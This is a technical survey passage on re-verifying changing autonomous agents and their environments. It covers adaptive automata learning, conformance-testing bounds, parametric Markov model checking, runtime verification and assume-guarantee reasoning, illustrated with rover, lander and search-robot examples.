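The rover from the L\* example can collect a sample (c) or deliver all the samples it holds (d), and it has room for two. Suppose one of its two bins jams. Mission control hasn't noticed the jam, but it now wants each sample delivered separately, so the rover must never collect twice in a row.

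The old automaton violates this requirement, with cc as the counterexample. When the engineers try cc on the rover, it collects once and cannot collect again. The counterexample is a false alarm, but it reveals an error in the model. L\* now starts with the old access sequences (the empty word, c and cc) and the old continuations c and cc. Running cc, dcc and cdcc on the rover is enough to fill the table.

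| Word | Possible as it stands? | Possible with c added? | Possible with cc added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty word | yes | yes | no |
| c | yes | no | no |
| cc | no | no | no |
| d | yes | yes | no |
| cd | yes | yes | no |

The rows for d and cd match the row for the empty word, so delivering always leads back to the start. The new automaton has two states, one for an empty hold and one for a full hold, and it satisfies the requirement. The engineers can then test whether the rover does anything this automaton leaves out.

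If the old model had passed the first check, nothing would have followed about the rover.

Groce and colleagues also describe which changes are easy to learn. A removed transition disappears from the new model as soon as the learner tries it. If a transition now leads to a different existing state, the old separating sequences will often identify that state. New functionality is harder, because the old separating sequences may not distinguish the new states from each other or from the old ones. In the worst case, the user must now enter a security code before anything else, so every old access sequence fails even though the rest of the machine is unchanged.

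Groce and colleagues tried the method on two versions of a cache coherence protocol, which keeps copies of shared data consistent. They deliberately altered the models and checked properties that the real systems violated.

| System | Time from scratch | Time with both old lists | States learned from scratch | States learned with both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 states | 934–1,263 s | 195–227 s | 174–274 | 489 |
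| 136 states | 913–13,917 s | 7–10 s | 79–114 | 134 |

They report that learning from scratch was 2.2 to 100 times slower. Their tables show a wider range, from 1.25 times slower than using only the old separating sequences to about 2,000 times slower than using both lists.

Learning from scratch gave shorter counterexamples. On the larger system they had 90 to 160 steps, compared with 211 or 539 for the adaptive method, because the model checker ran on small, crude models first. If a short error exists, learning from scratch may expose it in a form that is easier to understand.

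Since every property in these experiments was false, a run could stop at the first real counterexample. Showing that a property holds requires a model equivalent to the system, and even with both old lists, the learned model of the larger system was 40 states short. Groce and colleagues also cite work that used L\* to generate assumptions about a component's surroundings, in which adaptive learning did no better than an improved version of L\*.

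### Reusing a classification tree

Later algorithms store the distinctions between states in a tree instead of a table. *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva, 2022) starts from the classification tree of the previous version. Each branching point holds a continuation, and each leaf holds the access sequence of one state. To find which state a word leads to, the learner runs the word followed by the continuation at each branching point it reaches, and the answer determines which branch it follows, until it arrives at a leaf. The tree for the original rover has three branching points.

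1. Is the word possible? If not, it belongs with ccc, the state for impossible words.
2. Is it still possible with c added? If not, it belongs with cc, the full hold.
3. Is it still possible with cc added? If not, it belongs with c, the half-full hold. If so, it belongs with the empty word.

After a change, the learner sends each leaf's access sequence down the tree. If the sequence arrives at a different leaf, the old distinction no longer holds there, and the learner deletes the original leaf. Any two remaining leaves represent states that the current system distinguishes.

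Suppose both bins work, but a rover with a full hold now delivers only one of its two samples. All four leaves pass. When the learner classifies ccd, it finds that c is still possible afterwards but cc is not, so it learns without a counterexample that delivering from a full hold now leads to the half-full state.

The jammed bin is just as simple a fault but does far more damage. Whatever order the learner visits the leaves in, at most one of the three leaves for possible words survives. The rover still has two such states, so the learner has to rediscover the other from a counterexample. How much of an old tree can be reused depends on whether its questions still separate the states, which can't be judged from the size of the change.

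Ferreira and colleagues tested the algorithm on random automata. In one set of experiments they added a state, removed one, redirected a transition and switched a state between accepting and rejecting. In the other they attached a new three-state feature. Averaged over 300 runs, the number of queries settled at 25–30% below that of the best earlier adaptive method. The algorithm also beat learning from scratch at every size they tried.

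The learner did not always make progress straight after a change, because the old model was already nearly right and the random search for a counterexample could take many queries. The learner also has to know when the change happened.

### Matching states and combining old models

The security-code example defeats methods that rely on old access sequences. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning*, avoid this by comparing states by what they do, however the system reaches them. For each state it has found, their learner computes a matching degree with every state of the old model:

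matching degree = observed outputs on which the two states agree / all observed outputs from the new state

In an example from the paper, a new state agrees with one old state on all five outputs and with another on only three, so the learner matches it to the first. If an action in the old model leads from the matched state to one that resembles no state found so far, the same action may lead to an undiscovered state in the new system. The learner tests this with the old separating sequences. A wrong match leads to extra queries but can't put a false transition into the new model, because the learner still observes every answer on the new system.

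Kruger and colleagues altered six protocol models in 14 ways each and learned the altered versions using the originals as guides. Learning from scratch with L#, a newer alternative to L\*, took 1.5 to 91 times as many inputs, depending on the alteration. The tree-based algorithm of Ferreira and colleagues did slightly better than state matching on two alterations, but on another it used 373.9 million inputs, more than the 244.3 million that the ordinary tree-based learner needed without an old model.

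That system joined the original to a scrambled copy with random transitions. State matching needed 141.1 million inputs on it because it kept matching scrambled states to original ones. A stricter version that accepted only exact matches needed 36.8 million.

The learner can also use several old models at once by pooling their access sequences and computing separating sequences for all their states together. The next table covers three systems that each combine the original with the scrambled copy. The figures are millions of inputs, summed over the six protocols and 30 runs of each.

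| Altered system | No old model | Original only | Scrambled copy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration 8 | 100.1 | 68.1 | 96.3 | 25.7 |
| Alteration 9 | 313.9 | 141.1 | 263.0 | 35.3 |
| Alteration 14 | 234.9 | 7.2 | 212.1 | 3.2 |

The scrambled copy alone reduced the learning effort by only 4% to 16%, but adding it to the original at least halved the effort in every case. In another experiment, the learner used other implementations of the same network protocol as guides. Using all of them usually worked about as well as using the best one, so an engineer with several old versions of an agent may not need to know which is closest to the current one.

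### Changes that nobody announced

Most of these methods start when someone reports a change. But an agent that keeps learning may change between two queries, and the learner then receives answers that no single automaton can produce. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) treats such a contradiction as a sign that an earlier observation may be wrong or out of date.

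The framework stores all observations in a tree outside the learner. The learner's queries go to this tree first, and the system runs only when the tree has no answer. When a new run contradicts the tree, one of two rules applies. The "most recent" rule replaces the old answer, which suits a system that has changed. The "most frequent" rule keeps the answer that has occurred more often, which suits noisy observations. The learner then restarts and rebuilds its model from the stored observations, without repeating any runs.

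Suppose that before the jam, the tree recorded both cc and dcc as possible. A test then runs cc, and the rover can't complete it. Under "most recent", the program corrects the record for cc, but dcc stays in the tree because no new run has contradicted it. The learner might then build an automaton in which the rover can hold one sample before its first delivery and two afterwards, which was never true of the rover. The error lasts until a test repeats dcc.

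The user also has to decide in advance whether to treat contradictory answers as noise or as a change in the agent, because a policy that chooses its actions at random produces them even when it hasn't changed.

Ferreira, Henry and colleagues evaluated the framework only on noise, using 36 models of real systems with 4 to 66 states. It learned the correct model in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the standard approach. They also argued that it could handle changing systems, the case that matters most for a learning agent, but left testing this to future work.

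They contrast their approach with lifelong learning, which runs automata learning and model checking together throughout a system's development. Lifelong learning finds bugs early, but someone has to restart the learning by hand after each correction.

### Testing depends on a bound

Each of these methods produces a model that has passed some tests. In the noise experiments, searching for mismatches between the model and the system took up 66.3% of all testing on average, and 89.1% under the standard approach.

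As in black-box checking, a guarantee usually depends on an assumed limit on the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that, without an assumption of this kind, a system may match the model throughout the longest test and differ afterwards.

Suppose the model has n states and the agent may have up to e more. The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s, runs every combination of three parts:

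access sequence · any sequence of up to e + 1 actions · separating sequence

The access sequence reaches a known state. The agent can reach any extra state from the known states within e actions, because a shortest path never visits the same extra state twice. Following each transition out of that state takes one more action, and the separating sequence checks where the transition led.

The middle part is why the method needs so many tests. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) states that, with p actions, the number of tests grows in proportion to n² · pᵉ⁺¹. Each extra state therefore multiplies the number of tests by about p, or about 12 for an agent with 12 actions. The table assumes a ten-state model and one separating sequence per state, and counts only the longest tests.

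| Extra states allowed | Tests | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 1,440 | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 17,280 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 207,360 | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 29.9 million | 346 days |
| 10 | 7.4 trillion | 235,000 years |

Vaandrager and Melse observe that a single additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. A ten-state agent that learns to remember one more fact could therefore gain ten states, as in the last row.

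An old model helps the learner reach the right automaton sooner, but confirming that the automaton is right takes as many tests as before. Published comparisons can obscure this because researchers usually know the target. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, counted the queries their tree-based learner needed to reach its final model. An engineer who doesn't know the target also has to run the tests that find no errors in the model.

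Vaandrager and Melse (2025) instead assume that every state of the system lies within k actions of a state that the known access sequences reach. This allows far more extra states. For a model of a TCP server (software that manages internet connections) with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 covers systems with up to 9,309 states. The W-method's test suite for two extra states already gives this stronger guarantee, so it requires no additional tests. Three newer methods, H, SPY and SPYH, do not always provide it.

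This assumption seems reasonable for an agent that has learned a short variation on an old routine. It fails for a fault that appears only after one particular sequence of ten actions. The number of tests still grows exponentially with k. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults satisfy the assumption, but they cite experiments on a speed monitor and an airbag controller in which W-method suites did significantly better than random tests, even on faults outside the assumed limits.

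### Using an old model as a hint or as a fact

Another way to run fewer tests is to skip sequences that the agent supposedly can't perform. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, give the learner a reference automaton for the sequences that do not cause errors. They apply this method to systems where an error is permanent, such as a closed network connection.

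With a perfect reference, the learner can need far fewer inputs. It needed 8,368 on average to learn a 115-state component of a chip-making machine. Without the reference, it had found only 73 states after a million inputs. But the researchers derived that reference from the correct model, which they already had, and they acknowledge that nobody could realistically obtain a perfect reference for this machine.

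They also tested what happens when the reference is wrong, using 18 implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In one experiment, they redirected four transitions in a correct reference. When the learner treated every sequence the reference excluded as an error, it produced a wrong model in 55.6% of runs, with no warning. With references learned from recorded behaviour, it did so in 87.1% of runs. When the learner used the same references only as hints and checked everything on the system, it never produced a wrong model, but this usually took about as much work as learning without a reference.

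After an agent changes, its old automaton is an unreliable reference because the agent may have learned to do something that the automaton rules out. If the learner skips the sequences that the old automaton rules out, it can miss the new behaviour that the re-check was meant to find.

None of these papers tests its method on a learned policy. Their experiments use cache and network protocols, industrial software, runtime monitors and random automata. Like L\*, the methods need only inputs and outputs, so in principle they could work on a retrained network. How much work they would save depends on how many transitions a typical round of training redirects, which the experiments don't measure.

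## Recomputing probabilities when the environment shifts

An agent's chances of success can change even when the agent does not, for example when dust settles on the ground a rover has to cross. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) state in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that some verdicts still hold after such a shift if no transition's probability falls to zero or rises from zero. Under that condition, an agent that was certain to reach some set of states, or certain not to reach it, remains so.

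Dust that only makes existing transitions more or less likely therefore can't break an invariance property such as P1. It can break a requirement with a probability threshold, such as "the task succeeds with probability at least 0.95", so the probability has to be recalculated.

### Leaving the probabilities as symbols

Parametric model checking does most of that calculation in advance. The engineer writes the uncertain probabilities as symbols, called parameters, and the model checker returns a formula instead of a number. After a shift, a program only has to put the new values into the formula.

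The usual algorithm is state elimination. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018), in *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains*, trace it to Daws, who adapted a textbook method for turning an automaton into a regular expression. The algorithm removes one state at a time and reroutes the paths that went through it. When it removes state e, it updates the probability between every state s that leads to e and every state t that e leads to:

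new P(s, t) = P(s, t) + P(s, e) · P(e, t) / (1 − P(e, e))

The division accounts for any steps the chain spends in e before moving on, because 1 + P(e, e) + P(e, e)² + … = 1 / (1 − P(e, e)). When only the initial state and the target are left, the transition probability between them is the probability of reaching the target.

Suppose a rover is trying to pick up a sample. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and fails for good with probability f, perhaps because the sample rolls away. Otherwise the rover tries again, which has probability 1 − p − f. Eliminating the "trying" state gives

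probability of eventual success = p / (1 − (1 − p − f)) = p / (p + f)

A similar calculation gives the mean number of attempts, 1 / (p + f). The table shows the values before and after a shift, and what they would have been if only one of the two probabilities had changed.

| Situation | p | f | Eventual success | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.989 | 1.10 |
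| After the shift | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.909 | 1.82 |
| Only p moves | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 1.96 |
| Only f moves | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.947 | 1.05 |

If the rover must eventually succeed with probability at least 0.95, the formula requires p ≥ 19f. This holds before the shift, when p is 0.9 and 19f is 0.19, but fails afterwards, when p is 0.5 and 19f is 0.95. The rise in f breaks the requirement even if p stays at 0.9, whereas the fall in p alone would have made the rover slower without breaking it.

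Retries may also pass through several states. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) use the example of a fruit-picking robot in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*. The robot gets into position with probability a, and the pick then fails with probability b. After a failed pick, the robot repositions itself and tries again with probability r. If it gives up or can't get into position, the task fails.

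1. Eliminate the state in which the robot decides whether to retry. The picking state now leads back to positioning with probability br.
2. Eliminate the picking state. Positioning now leads to success with probability a(1 − b) and back to itself with probability abr.
3. Eliminate the positioning state, which divides by 1 − abr.

probability of success = a(1 − b) / (1 − abr)

With a = 0.95, b = 0.2 and r = 0.9, the robot succeeds with probability 0.917. If b rises to 0.4, this falls to 0.866.

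These formulas assume that every transition in the model remains possible. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that the probability varies continuously under this assumption. It can jump when a transition disappears. If f is zero in the retry example, the formula gives a success probability of 1 for every p above zero, but at p = 0 the rover retries forever and never succeeds. The success probability stays at 1 as p approaches zero, so it can't be used to anticipate the jump, but the mean number of attempts can, because it grows without limit.

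### The size of the formula

Suppose a task has ten stages and stage i fails with its own probability xᵢ. The task succeeds with probability

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − x₁₀)

Multiplying out a product of ten two-term factors can give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017) prove in *Parametric Markov Chains* that such growth can be unavoidable when a formula is written as a sum of terms. For one family of chains with k parameters and k + 3 states, even the shortest sum has 2ᵏ terms. This refutes an earlier paper's claim that such formulas can always be computed in polynomial time, although they can be when there is only one parameter.

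In practice, the number of parameters often affects solving time more than the number of states does. Hutschenreiter and colleagues timed two solvers in the model checker Storm against fraction-free elimination, a long-known technique for solving equations. As far as they knew, nobody had yet tried it on parametric Markov chains. Storm's solvers keep formulas short by cancelling common factors, which is slow when there are many parameters. Fraction-free elimination avoids that step by dividing only by factors known in advance to divide exactly. In the table, the fully connected chains have a separate parameter for every transition, and Crowds is a protocol for anonymous communication.

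| Model | Equations | Parameters | Faster of Storm's two solvers | Fraction-free elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected chain | 4 | 20 | 0.47 s | 0.06 s |
| Fully connected chain | 5 | 30 | 42 s | 2.1 s |
| Fully connected chain | 6 | 42 | over 30 min | 221 s |
| Crowds | 2,928 | 2 | 5.5 s | 1,272 s |
| Crowds | 25,103 | 2 | 140 s | over 30 min |

Another remedy is to leave the formula unexpanded. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018), in *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains*, store it as an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions, multiplications and inversions in which a repeated sub-expression appears only once. Each elimination step adds a few nodes to the graph, without having to cancel common factors. In their model checker, ePMC, this was often 20 to 120 times faster than storing fractions of polynomials.

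One test used a file-transfer protocol with 39,468 states and two parameters. The circuit method took 23 seconds to eliminate the states and evaluate the result for 249,001 pairs of parameter values. Storm's ordinary numerical method, run separately for each pair, took 596 seconds. The tools that stored fractions either ran out of memory or exceeded the one-hour limit. But on a model of a server with eight clients, which has only 3,072 states, the circuit method took more than an hour, while Storm's numerical method finished in 33 minutes.

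A circuit may have millions of nodes, which makes it useless to a human reader. But an agent in the field can evaluate it in time proportional to the number of nodes, whatever the parameter values, so engineers can work out before deployment how long each re-check will take. Iterative numerical methods have no such fixed running time because they repeat a calculation until it converges.

*Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) deals with large formulas by splitting the model. As *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022) explains, the algorithm finds formulas for fragments of the chain, builds a smaller chain that represents the fragments, and solves that smaller chain. The output is a list of short formulas, some of which use the results of others, instead of one long formula.

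### Choices as well as parameters

In a Markov decision process, each policy gives its own formula for the probability of reaching a target. Some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does as well as any other, so the highest achievable probability is the largest value among finitely many formulas. But even with only two actions in each of 20 states, there are 2²⁰ such policies, or about a million.

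State elimination also becomes harder, because removing a state where the agent has a choice means folding that choice into the actions of earlier states. If an action leads to either of two states with three options each, removing both states replaces the action with nine combined ones. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) uses this kind of elimination for models with deadlines. The number of actions grows exponentially along a chain of such states, but according to the paper, these chains tend to be short in practice.

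At run time, the program has the current parameter values or estimates of them. Computing the best and worst probabilities over all policies then takes polynomial time. Choosing the values is harder, as when an engineer looks for settings that would bring a system back within its limits. The table gives the complexity results of Junges and colleagues for deciding whether some parameter values make the probability of reaching a target meet a given limit. The results apply to models in which every probability is a constant, a parameter x or its complement 1 − x.

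| Model | Comparison with the limit | Fixed number of parameters | Any number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | ≥ or ≤ | in P | ETR-complete |
| Markov chain | > or < | in P | NP-hard |
| Markov decision process, at least one policy must comply | ≥ or ≤ | in NP | ETR-complete |
| Markov decision process, at least one policy must comply | > or < | in NP | NP-hard |
| Markov decision process, every policy must comply | any of the four | in NP | ETR-complete |

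P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can verify in polynomial time. The hardest problems in ETR (the existential theory of the reals) are called ETR-complete, and they are as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ETR contains all of NP and every problem in the table.

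The first row holds even for chains without loops. Junges and colleagues prove this by building, from almost any polynomial, a small chain whose success probability is a shifted and rescaled copy of that polynomial. Finding parameters for the chain then amounts to determining whether the polynomial can reach a given value. Nobody had settled whether the problem is also ETR-complete for strict limits on a chain. Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) note in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* that the opposite question, whether a limit holds for all values of the parameters, is coETR-complete.

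### Reusing eliminations when the structure changes

A shift may also add or remove states. The main example of Gainer and colleagues in their paper on incremental verification is Zeroconf, a protocol by which a device joining a network chooses its own address. The address is already in use with probability q. To find out, the device sends up to n queries, each of which misses the conflict with probability m. If any query detects the conflict, the device picks another address and starts again. If all n miss it, the device wrongly keeps the address, which happens with probability

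q · mⁿ / (1 − q(1 − mⁿ))

With q = 0.5 and m = 0.1, this is about 0.0099 for two queries and 0.0010 for three.

Each extra query adds a state to the chain. The engineer first marks the states where changes may happen, which Gainer and colleagues call volatile. The algorithm then eliminates all the other states before the volatile ones and stores the results, so that it can reuse them after a change instead of starting over.

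1. Remove the non-volatile states without recalculating anything, and read their combined effect from the stored results.
2. Take the volatile states in their old order. If neither a state nor any of its neighbours has changed, reuse its stored elimination as well.
3. Otherwise, eliminate the state again and treat its neighbours as changed too, because their transitions are now different.
4. Eliminate any new states.

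The answer is exact because the order of elimination does not affect the final probability. In Zeroconf, the new query goes in front of the old ones, so nearly all the earlier work remains valid. Going from 100 queries to 101 takes three eliminations instead of 102.

Gainer and colleagues measured the savings in arithmetic operations and gave no running times for this method. They analysed Zeroconf for every number of queries from 1 to 200. The total number of operations grew quadratically when they started afresh each time and linearly when they reused eliminations, since each update then took a constant number of operations.

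They also tried the method on a model of clocks that synchronise like fireflies. The savings were substantial, but they shrank as the model gained transitions, because each change then affected more states. Changing how strongly the clocks were coupled altered so much of the model that the researchers saw no way to reuse anything. Gordon's restarted search has a similar weakness in densely connected automata. The method also requires someone to predict where the changes will occur, which is easier for a protocol with an adjustable setting than for a rover on unfamiliar ground.

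### Verification while the software runs

*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) argues that critical self-adaptive software should continually verify its adaptation decisions as its environment changes. *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gerasimou, 2016) describes the approach as closed-loop control. The software observes itself and its environment, updates the probabilities in a model, and checks the requirements on that model. If a requirement fails, the software looks for a configuration that meets them all.

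*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) applies such a loop, called ENTRUST, to an unmanned underwater vehicle with several sensors. Engineers write the model by hand for each application, and the loop estimates the model's probabilities and rates from sensor data while the vehicle operates.

A common way to update a probability is Bayesian estimation, which combines an initial belief with what the software observes. Gerasimou and Zhao describe the belief by a best guess p₀ and a strength n₀, which is the number of observations the guess is worth. If an event then happens k times in n opportunities, the new estimate is

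(n₀ · p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

The initial guess is often hard to supply, because few experts know how often a robot moves from one state of a model to another. Gerasimou and Zhao therefore ask for figures that people can observe directly, such as a success rate of 0.8 and an average time of 4.75 seconds over 200 similar missions. Their program, EPIK, uses the formulas from parametric model checking to search for transition probabilities that would produce those figures. It can then use these probabilities to predict quantities nobody has recorded, such as energy consumption.

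This estimator gives every observation equal weight, however old, which suits a fixed environment but delays the detection of a shift. Suppose the sample-collecting rover makes 1,000 attempts at the original rates, p = 0.9 and f = 0.01, before they shift to 0.5 and 0.05. After m more attempts, the estimates are on average

p = (900 + 0.5m) / (1,000 + m) and f = (10 + 0.05m) / (1,000 + m)

On these estimates, the condition p ≥ 19f fails only when 900 + 0.5m is less than 190 + 0.95m, so m must be at least 1,578. At 20 attempts a day, the program would keep reporting for 79 days that the requirement holds, while the true probability of success is 0.909. The delay is proportional to the length of the earlier record, so a rover that has worked longer under stable conditions takes longer to detect a change.

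One solution is to use only the most recent attempts. A shorter window reacts faster, but it contains so few permanent failures that the estimates can easily be wrong by chance. The table shows this for the same shift, with an alarm whenever the estimates violate p ≥ 19f.

| Attempts in the window | Attempts until the average estimates violate the condition | Chance of an alarm before the shift | Chance of no alarm when the whole window is after the shift |
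|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 1.4% | 28% |
| 200 | 123 | under 0.01% | 6% |

The formula is exact in all these cases. Errors come from the values put into it, and evaluating it faster does not reduce them. Rare events cause the most trouble, because a rover that loses one sample in a hundred has to make hundreds of attempts before anyone can tell whether the rate has changed. Checking the requirement over a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single estimate gives some protection.

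### Retraining changes the chain

Further training can shift the probabilities even if the environment stays the same, because the chain depends on the policy too. Let σ(s, a) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs*, define the resulting chain by

P_σ(s, s′) = Σ σ(s, a) · P(s, a, s′)

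where the sum runs over all actions a. Retraining changes σ, and with it every transition probability out of the states where the policy now behaves differently.

Take the earlier rover with a slow and a fast route, which trap it with probability 0.001 and 0.002 per trip. If the policy chooses the fast route with probability w on each of ten trips, the total risk is

1 − (0.999 − 0.001w)¹⁰

This stays within the limit of 0.01 only if w is at most about 0.0045, so the policy would fail if retraining made it take the fast route on one trip in a hundred.

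Here w is another parameter, so re-checking the policy after each round of training means evaluating one formula. That works for a single decision, but a policy that makes separate random choices in thousands of states would need thousands of parameters. Cubuktepe and colleagues report that the formula-based tools of 2017 could handle millions of states but only a few parameters. Their method instead uses convex optimisation to search directly for a policy and parameter values that meet the requirements. It handled models with up to 100,000 states and was relatively insensitive to the number of parameters, although the solutions it finds may not be optimal.

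Many trained policies always choose the same action in a given state. When retraining changes that choice, a new set of transitions replaces the old one, so a formula derived from the old chain may no longer apply. Reusing eliminations could help if the policy changed in only a few states, all marked in advance. If it changed almost everywhere, solving the equations again with the new numbers would probably be simpler.

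Observations of the environment can remain valid after an agent is retrained if the software records them separately for each action. Suppose a rover takes two routes equally often and gets stuck on 0.1% of trips on one and 0.2% on the other. If its log records only the overall rate of 0.15%, that figure no longer applies once the rover changes how often it takes each route, whereas the separate rates still do. A Markov chain estimated from recordings of a language-model agent has the same weakness as the overall rate, because its probabilities combine the agent's choices with the environment's responses.

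Two recent papers combine parametric models with machine learning. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses parametric structure to reduce the data needed to improve a policy safely. If several transitions share a parameter, such as the chance of slipping on sand, observing any one of them improves the estimate for all of them.

*Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (2025) considers Markov chains whose transition probabilities are the outputs of learned models, so a change in one input, such as a sensor reading, can change many probabilities at once. The paper treats the inputs, the probabilities and the long-run value of each state as unknowns in one optimisation problem, and looks for the highest and lowest overall value that the permitted inputs can produce. This is harder than checking an ordinary chain, whose fixed probabilities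 give linear equations, because the equations now multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values.

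## Verifying one agent for a whole class of environments

If an agent satisfies a property in every environment of some class, changing to another environment in the class requires no new check. Let the automaton E\* allow everything that any environment in the class can do. Then, as with deleting an edge, ℒ(A ⊗ E) ⊆ ℒ(A ⊗ E\*) for every member E, so one successful check of A ⊗ E\* covers the whole class.

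### Allowing every possible input

The widest class has no restrictions on the environment. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, use it for robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft in which a separate program makes the high-level decisions. In an aircraft, an autopilot flies the route, and the decision program acts only when the destination changes or something goes wrong. The program stores beliefs, which are statements it treats as true, and intentions, which are goals it is pursuing. Its sensor inputs are usually yes-or-no, such as whether a survivor is in view.

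Whenever the program reads inputs, the model checker tries every combination. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations each time, so the state space grows quickly, but nobody has to model how the environment produces the inputs.

In one scenario, a robot searches collapsed buildings for a survivor. Writing B for "the robot believes", one requirement is

□ (B can-leave → (B found ∨ B area-empty))

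The model checker confirmed that this holds for all inputs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) describe the scenario in more detail in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They also verified, on a grid of nine squares, that if the robot never believes it sees a survivor, it eventually believes it has been in every square.

Neither result means that the robot finds anyone. If a survivor lies under rubble that the sensors can't penetrate, the robot may conclude that the area is empty and leave, and it will have met both requirements. To prove that it finds the survivor, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions:

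- the robot believes it sees the survivor exactly when they are in the same square;
- the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there;
- the survivor does not move.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the survivor. Then it eventually believes it is in the survivor's square, and since its beliefs about its position are correct, it is there. But then its sensors must show the survivor, which contradicts the assumption. So the robot must at some point believe it sees the survivor, and because its sensors are accurate, the two are then in the same square.

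If smoke later blocks the camera's view, the assumption about the sensors fails, and so does the proof that the robot finds the survivor. The results about the program's decisions still hold, so nobody has to repeat those checks.

Safety requirements change in the same way. Instead of proving that nothing bad happens, Fisher and colleagues prove that the agent never intends anything that it believes will lead to something bad. With I for "the agent intends", they write this as

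B (φ → ◇ bad) → ¬ I φ

Fisher and colleagues argue that this is as much as anyone can reasonably promise, because no model of the real world is exact, and that it separates deliberate harm from accidents. The requirement doesn't prevent accidents, and an agent whose program contains nothing about a particular danger satisfies it vacuously. Fisher and colleagues leave it to other methods to check whether the agent's beliefs are accurate.

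In their satellite scenario, the guarantee weakens as the assumptions do. If the satellite's manoeuvres always work, it eventually comes to believe permanently that it is on its path. If its thrusters may fail beyond repair, the strongest result they report is that it eventually either holds that belief permanently or has informed ground control of a problem.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Many properties fail if the environment may do anything. The lander can't satisfy P1 if rover I may deliver at any moment, so the proof needs an assumption about the rovers. Call it H. The assume-guarantee rule has two premises and a conclusion:

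1. A ⊗ H ⊨ P (the agent satisfies the property in any environment that meets the assumption)
2. E ⊨ H (the environment meets the assumption)

Therefore A ⊗ E ⊨ P.

By premise 2, ℒ(E) ⊆ ℒ(H), so ℒ(A ⊗ E) ⊆ ℒ(A ⊗ H). By premise 1, ℒ(A ⊗ H) ⊆ ℒ(P), so ℒ(A ⊗ E) ⊆ ℒ(P). In the special case of an unrestricted environment, H allows everything and premise 2 holds automatically.

For the lander and P1, a suitable H is the condition that rover I never delivers while the lander is in TRANSMITTING. As an automaton, H follows the lander's original plan step by step and blocks I-deliver wherever that plan puts the lander in TRANSMITTING.

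If rover I learns, the engineers only need to check the two rovers against H. If the lander learns, they only need to check the new lander together with H. The redirected transition from the earlier example fails this check. The original plan would have moved the lander to RECEIVING after the first step, so H permits rover I to deliver then. But the altered lander is still in TRANSMITTING and may transmit.

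| What changes | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | re-check | still holds |
| The environment | still holds | re-check |
| The property | re-check | still holds |
| The assumption | re-check | re-check |

A failed premise doesn't always mean the property fails, because H may forbid something harmless. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) gives an example with two components. Input takes in an item, sends it to Output and waits for an acknowledgement. Output emits the item and then sends the acknowledgement. The property requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input.

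Their program proved this using an assumption that, among other things, forbids Output from acknowledging an item immediately after receiving it. They then replaced Output with a version that can accept several items before putting one out. Premise 1 was unaffected, but premise 2 failed on the sequence send, send, output. That sequence can't occur, because Input never sends a second item before Output acknowledges the first. The property still held, but proving it required a new assumption.

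### The weakest assumption

The weakest assumption, W, excludes only the behaviour that would break the property. For every environment E,

A ⊗ E ⊨ P ⟺ E ⊨ W

Given W, checking premise 2 after the environment changes shows whether the property still holds. The lander's assumption about rover I is the weakest one for P1, because the lander can always transmit when it is in TRANSMITTING.

Cobleigh and colleagues use L\* to learn an assumption automatically.

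1. L\* asks whether a given sequence of actions is acceptable. The model checker runs the agent with that sequence and reports whether the property can fail.
2. When L\* proposes an assumption, the model checker tests premise 1. If it fails, the counterexample is a sequence that the assumption should have excluded.
3. If premise 1 holds, the model checker tests premise 2. If that holds too, the property is proved.
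4. If premise 2 fails, the program tries the counterexample on the agent. If the agent then breaks the property, the violation is real. Otherwise the assumption was too strict, and L\* corrects it.

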